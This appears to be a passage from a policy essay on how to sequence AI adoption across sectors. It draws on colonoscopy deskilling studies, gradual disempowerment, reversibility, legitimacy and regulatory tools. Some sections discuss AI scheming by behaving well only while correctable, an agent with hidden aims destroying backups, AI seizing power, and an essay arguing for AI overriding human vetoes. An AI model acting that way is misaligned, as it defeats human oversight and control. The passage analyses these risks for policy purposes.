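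Even in missile defence, automatic fire could be limited to far fewer situations than in 2003. A battery might fire automatically only at fast, steeply falling tracks, only when a second radar confirms them, and never in the corridors that friendly aircraft use to return to base. The first condition, which limits automatic fire to ballistic missiles, would probably have spared the Tornado, because the software mistook it for another kind of weapon. It would not have saved the F/A-18, because the false track looked like a ballistic missile. A second radar without the same interference would have shown that there was no missile.

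## Lasting dependence and other ways to choose the order

A hospital might be able to undo every mistake its AI system makes and still become unable to work without the system. The scores for the earlier cases don't account for this dependence, because each applies to only one kind of action. An order based on them also assumes that good conduct in an easy sector is evidence of how AI will behave in harder ones, and that somebody can choose the order.

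### Losing the skill to take over

Researchers have measured this kind of dependence in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor decides what to do. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

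In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate in the 648 examinations they did without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. The AI therefore seemed to help compared with other days in the same months, but the doctors did no better with it than they had before it arrived.

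The comparison of the two periods was not randomised, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The fall was also largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, which may have had a few unusually good months. Zhou (2025) judged in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, that some differences between the patients probably remained after statistical adjustment.

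The best reply comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
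|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using the AI, since the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. But the inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could hide a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall to about 23% is still within the margin of error. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one.

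The two studies are compatible with a real but temporary loss. In that case, doctors would do worst in the first days after a system fails, when patients most need them to do well.

A sector faces a more lasting problem if people never learn the skill. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect firms and workers to stop investing in abilities that AI may soon replace, even before it does. Suppose a grid company has 100 operators who can run the grid by hand, and needs at least 60 to do so. It stops training new ones when an AI takes over dispatch, and 8% leave each year. After six years 61 remain, and after seven years 56. Every dispatch decision in those years may have been easy to correct, but the company can no longer take the work back without first training more operators.

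### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a whole society. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people's work. A government that depends on workers for taxes and soldiers for safety has a reason to keep both reasonably content.

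If AI does most of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes no longer stop production, and people without wages have less to spend. A government funded by taxes from AI companies may come to resemble an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes.

Trouble in one system can then spread to the others. Companies may use their growing wealth to win laws that make them richer still. Remedies can also create new dependence, as when people who have lost their jobs come to rely on support from a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens, and that the loss could be "effectively irreversible". They argue that this could happen without any AI disobeying. A growing economy could hide the change for years.

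A ranking of sectors by reversibility assesses each sector separately, so it would not detect a fall in labour's share of national income caused by many sectors together. Kulveit and colleagues say that share has been around 60% in the US for more than a century. Suppose 20 sectors let AI take over work in which mistakes are easy to undo, and the share falls to 20%. Each sector would still have passed the reversibility test.

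The argument depends on AI adoption continuing while people's influence declines. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. In the early stages, people still have votes, savings and the power to strike, so they could interrupt the process. Some already object to AI's physical expansion. Castro cites a 2026 survey in which 57% of Americans opposed a data centre in their community.

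Kulveit and colleagues answer that each system puts pressure on the others, so people may try to resist and fail, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this slow loss of control. They propose ways to detect it, such as tracking AI's share of national income, how many major company decisions AI makes, and how much it spends unsupervised. These measures would be useful additions to any rule for sectors because they could help people notice the loss while voters can still respond.

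### Being able to take control back

Officials could also grade how reversible the handover itself is by estimating how long it would take people to resume running the sector and how much that would cost. They might want control back because the handover was a mistake, because the emergency that justified it is over, or because nobody can vouch for the next version of the system.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, supports a large handover to AI. It still recommends that an early handover include a legal process, much like a constitutional convention, through which people could retake control.

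An agency's legal powers are of little use if its staff can no longer do the work. The agency can keep its offices and powers while its staff spend ten years reviewing plans that an AI wrote. This gives them practice at judging plans, but little at making one under pressure. Their reports may sound competent long after they have lost that ability. If the AI performs well, nothing exposes the loss, and spare staff look like a waste of money.

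Regular practice without the AI is the obvious remedy. People with Control-IQ insulin pumps get it anyway, because the typical user's system is out of automatic mode for about 84 minutes a day. A clinic would have to arrange it, at some risk to its patients. Suppose doctors like the inexperienced Norwegians do 1,000 examinations a year and switch the AI off for 100 of them. If they find polyps at the rates the Norwegians did with AI and before it, they would miss polyps in about eight patients in whom they would have found them with the AI on.

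That amount of practice might not be enough. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without it, yet their detection rate fell. A sector therefore needs to test whether its people can take over, as well as schedule time for them to practise.

### What a good record cannot show

Starting in low-stakes sectors produces a record of how AI performs, and officials may treat a good record as a reason to let it act on its own in higher-stakes sectors. This reasoning works for ordinary errors if the new tasks resemble the old ones, but not for *scheming*, the term researchers use when an AI behaves well only while people can correct it.

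Suppose officials think a new system is probably sound but might be careless or scheming. It then completes 10,000 reversible tasks without a serious error.

| Type of system | Chance before the trial | Chance of a clean record | Chance after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 89% | About 100% | 98.9% |
| Careless, with one serious error per 1,000 tasks | 10% | 0.005% | Under 0.001% |
| Scheming | 1% | About 100% | 1.1% |

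The trial practically rules out carelessness. This slightly raises the probability that the system is scheming, because a scheming system would have produced the same record as a sound one. Another 10,000 tasks would barely change that probability.

Officials would need other evidence. Bentham's Bulldog suggests two kinds: good conduct in important situations where the AI could misbehave, or research on its internal workings that reveals its aims. The first is hard to get safely, because misbehaviour in a real situation could be disastrous, and a staged one is informative only if the AI can't tell it's staged.

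The best argument for starting with reversible work is that it limits what a scheming system can do while researchers look for better tests. Such a system might also act too early and reveal itself where the damage is small. However, the reversibility scores are valid only if nobody is trying to prevent recovery. An agent with hidden aims could destroy the backups first, so a company should give an agent reversible work only if the agent cannot access the means of recovery.

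### Putting coordination before AI research

Another approach is to order fields by how they affect all the others. In each field, people do better than AI at first. Later, teams of people and AI do better than either alone, and eventually AI may do so well that people add nothing. Chess and Go have passed through all three stages. Some researchers call the middle stage a *cyborg period* and expect it to be decisive, because people have much better tools and can still influence what happens next.

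These researchers see automating coordination before AI research as one promising order. If AI first helped governments and companies negotiate agreements and check that others kept them, rivals could agree on limits before AI research sped up. For the same reason, it would help if AI advanced safety research faster than capability research.

A ranking by reversibility could produce the opposite order. AI research is mostly writing code and running experiments, and code under version control scored among the best of any work in the case histories. But a thousand changes to code, each easy to undo, can add up to a system that people cannot control. According to Castro, Amodei named AI that helps to build its successors without adequate human supervision as a case where deployment may need to slow or stop. The reversibility of single actions is a poor guide here, and AI research should be an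 exception to the rule.

A complete order of this kind is harder to defend. The researchers who propose it doubt that anyone can predict the path well, and they recommend getting good at changing course, which is a reason to value reversibility. Coordination tools can also do harm, since companies could use them to fix prices as easily as to agree on safety limits.

### Handing over more, or sooner

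Forecasters who distinguish between handing trust to AI and handing it decisions expect powerful organisations to hand over trust too early and decisions too late. They think these organisations will, for instance, let AI run its own data centres and improve itself while it may still be untrustworthy. They also expect people to go on approving decisions long after their approval mostly causes delay. The result could be a period in which AI is able to seize power but isn't allowed to use its abilities on problems it could solve. The forecasters are not confident about this, partly because a trustworthy AI may still have goals that differ from its owners'.

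A rule based on reversibility fits the first half of this forecast, because people may never regain control lost to a hostile AI. The rule could make the second half worse by holding AI back from dangerous fields even where AI already decides better than people.

Bentham's Bulldog builds on that point to argue for letting AI make most high-stakes decisions, because future AI could be wiser, more ethical and much faster than people, and human societies have a long history of moral disasters such as slavery. In this view, giving people a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

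The essay is mainly about whether to hand over control to AI, and it sets conditions that no current system meets. People would need strong evidence that the AI is not scheming. The AI should have stable preferences, be skilled at moral philosophy and stay willing to revise its values. It should also have made good decisions at lower stakes, such as in running a company, and people should consult it on the biggest decisions before letting it make them alone. Like a rule based on reversibility, this puts the highest stakes last, but the essay's early stages would come late under that rule.

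Bentham's Bulldog also denies that human control is the safer starting point, because people have locked in harmful institutions for centuries and an AI could return power just as people could hand it over later. But people who keep power can give it up whenever they choose, and once they have done so, they can regain it only if the AI honours the agreement. The essay's legal process would therefore work only with an AI that deserved the trust.

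### Decisions that belong to people

Some objections to handing over control have nothing to do with mistakes. Suppose an AI could predict from people's records how each would vote, with 99% accuracy. A town could use those predictions to fill a council seat, and hold a real election if anyone complained. The decision would be slow, visible, easy to stop and easy to reverse, yet many residents would object that the choice was theirs to make.

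Several AI leaders made similar arguments in November 2026. Mills quoted Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, as saying "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei took the same side in his reply. According to Castro, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination, and compared the question to the old argument that autocrats decide faster. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they talk about human control without substantially changing what they build. Williams (2026) rejects the reply in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, calling support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's own writing.

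Mills had reported Amodei's earlier remark that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Bentham's Bulldog disagrees on this central point, arguing that voters already hand most decisions to representatives, that few people object to children being denied the vote, and that on several ethical views a system of government is only as good as its decisions. But voters can dismiss a representative at the next election. The comparison with chess also fails in politics, because people disagree about what counts as winning.

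Even if legitimacy matters in itself, people may not need to make every public decision. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to American administrative law, which governs agencies that know far more than the legislators who created them. Congress must give an agency a clear principle to follow and must be explicit when it delegates a major question. The agency must give its true reasons and let the public comment. Judges can then check that the agency followed the process, even if they can't tell whether it reached the best answer.

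Caputo proposes similar limits for AI that helps govern AI. An AI might work out the details of a safety threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. Some matters, such as the military use of autonomous AI, might have to stay with people or with AI under close human instruction. The requirement to give true reasons is the weak point. Caputo hopes that tools for examining an AI's reasoning will offer more assurance than courts get from human officials, but the UK AI Security Institute has found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, which makes that doubtful for now.

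Legitimacy works best as a filter before any scoring. A legislature could list the decisions that people must make, such as passing laws and convicting defendants, and apply the four criteria only to the rest.

### Competition and the tools that could enforce an order

Firms may adopt AI in the most profitable order, whatever anyone recommends. Suppose two insurers each pay a person £8 to approve a claim and make £5 profit on it. If one switches to an AI that does the job for £1, it can cut its price by £6 and still make £6. If the other matches that price without switching, it loses £1 on each claim. Kulveit and colleagues add that employers must pay human workers a minimum wage and pay payroll taxes, while AI carries few such costs, and that governments face similar pressure from rival states.

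The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported a lecture in which Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that industry insiders agree on a future where AI sidelines humans because they think it inevitable, even if they don't think it good. He urged his audience to reject that view. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a version of the lecture that gives his personal views, Ball expects governments to make much of their AI policy amid overlapping emergencies. An order that officials agreed on beforehand would be especially useful then.

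But firms compete within rules. Doctronic could renew prescriptions in Utah only because the state waived its requirements. Governments have four main tools for making firms follow a chosen order.

| Tool | How it could enforce an order | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | A regulator lets AI act alone only after a firm has shown that people can stop it, undo its mistakes and take over the work | A general-purpose agent can do regulated work that nobody licensed it for |
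| Procurement | A government buys only systems that meet those conditions | It reaches only what the government buys |
| Liability | A firm pays for the harm its system does | A firm can't pay more than it has |
| Compulsory insurance | A firm needs cover before its AI may act alone | Insurers have little data, and one faulty model could lead to claims from many customers at once |

Governments can set the order directly through licensing and procurement. Licensing suits medicine, banking and power, where firms already need permission to operate. In weapons and public benefits, the government is the main customer, so procurement is a better fit, and contracts could require regular drills in working without the AI.

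Liability and insurance work through prices. Suppose a firm worth £10 million can save £1 million a year by letting an AI act alone, with a 1% chance each year of causing £1 billion of damage. The expected damage is £10 million a year. But the firm can lose at most what it owns, so its expected loss is only £100,000, and it goes ahead. If the law required full cover, an insurer would have to charge about £10 million a year, and the firm would keep a person overseeing the AI. Liability alone is therefore weakest where the possible harm is largest, and compulsory insurance can partly correct that.

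None of these tools binds a rival country. Mills notes that Amodei has said democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. Governments can probably make hospitals and power grids follow the chosen order, because these rarely lose customers to foreign competitors by keeping a person in the loop. For weapons and AI research, governments would need an agreement with rival countries.
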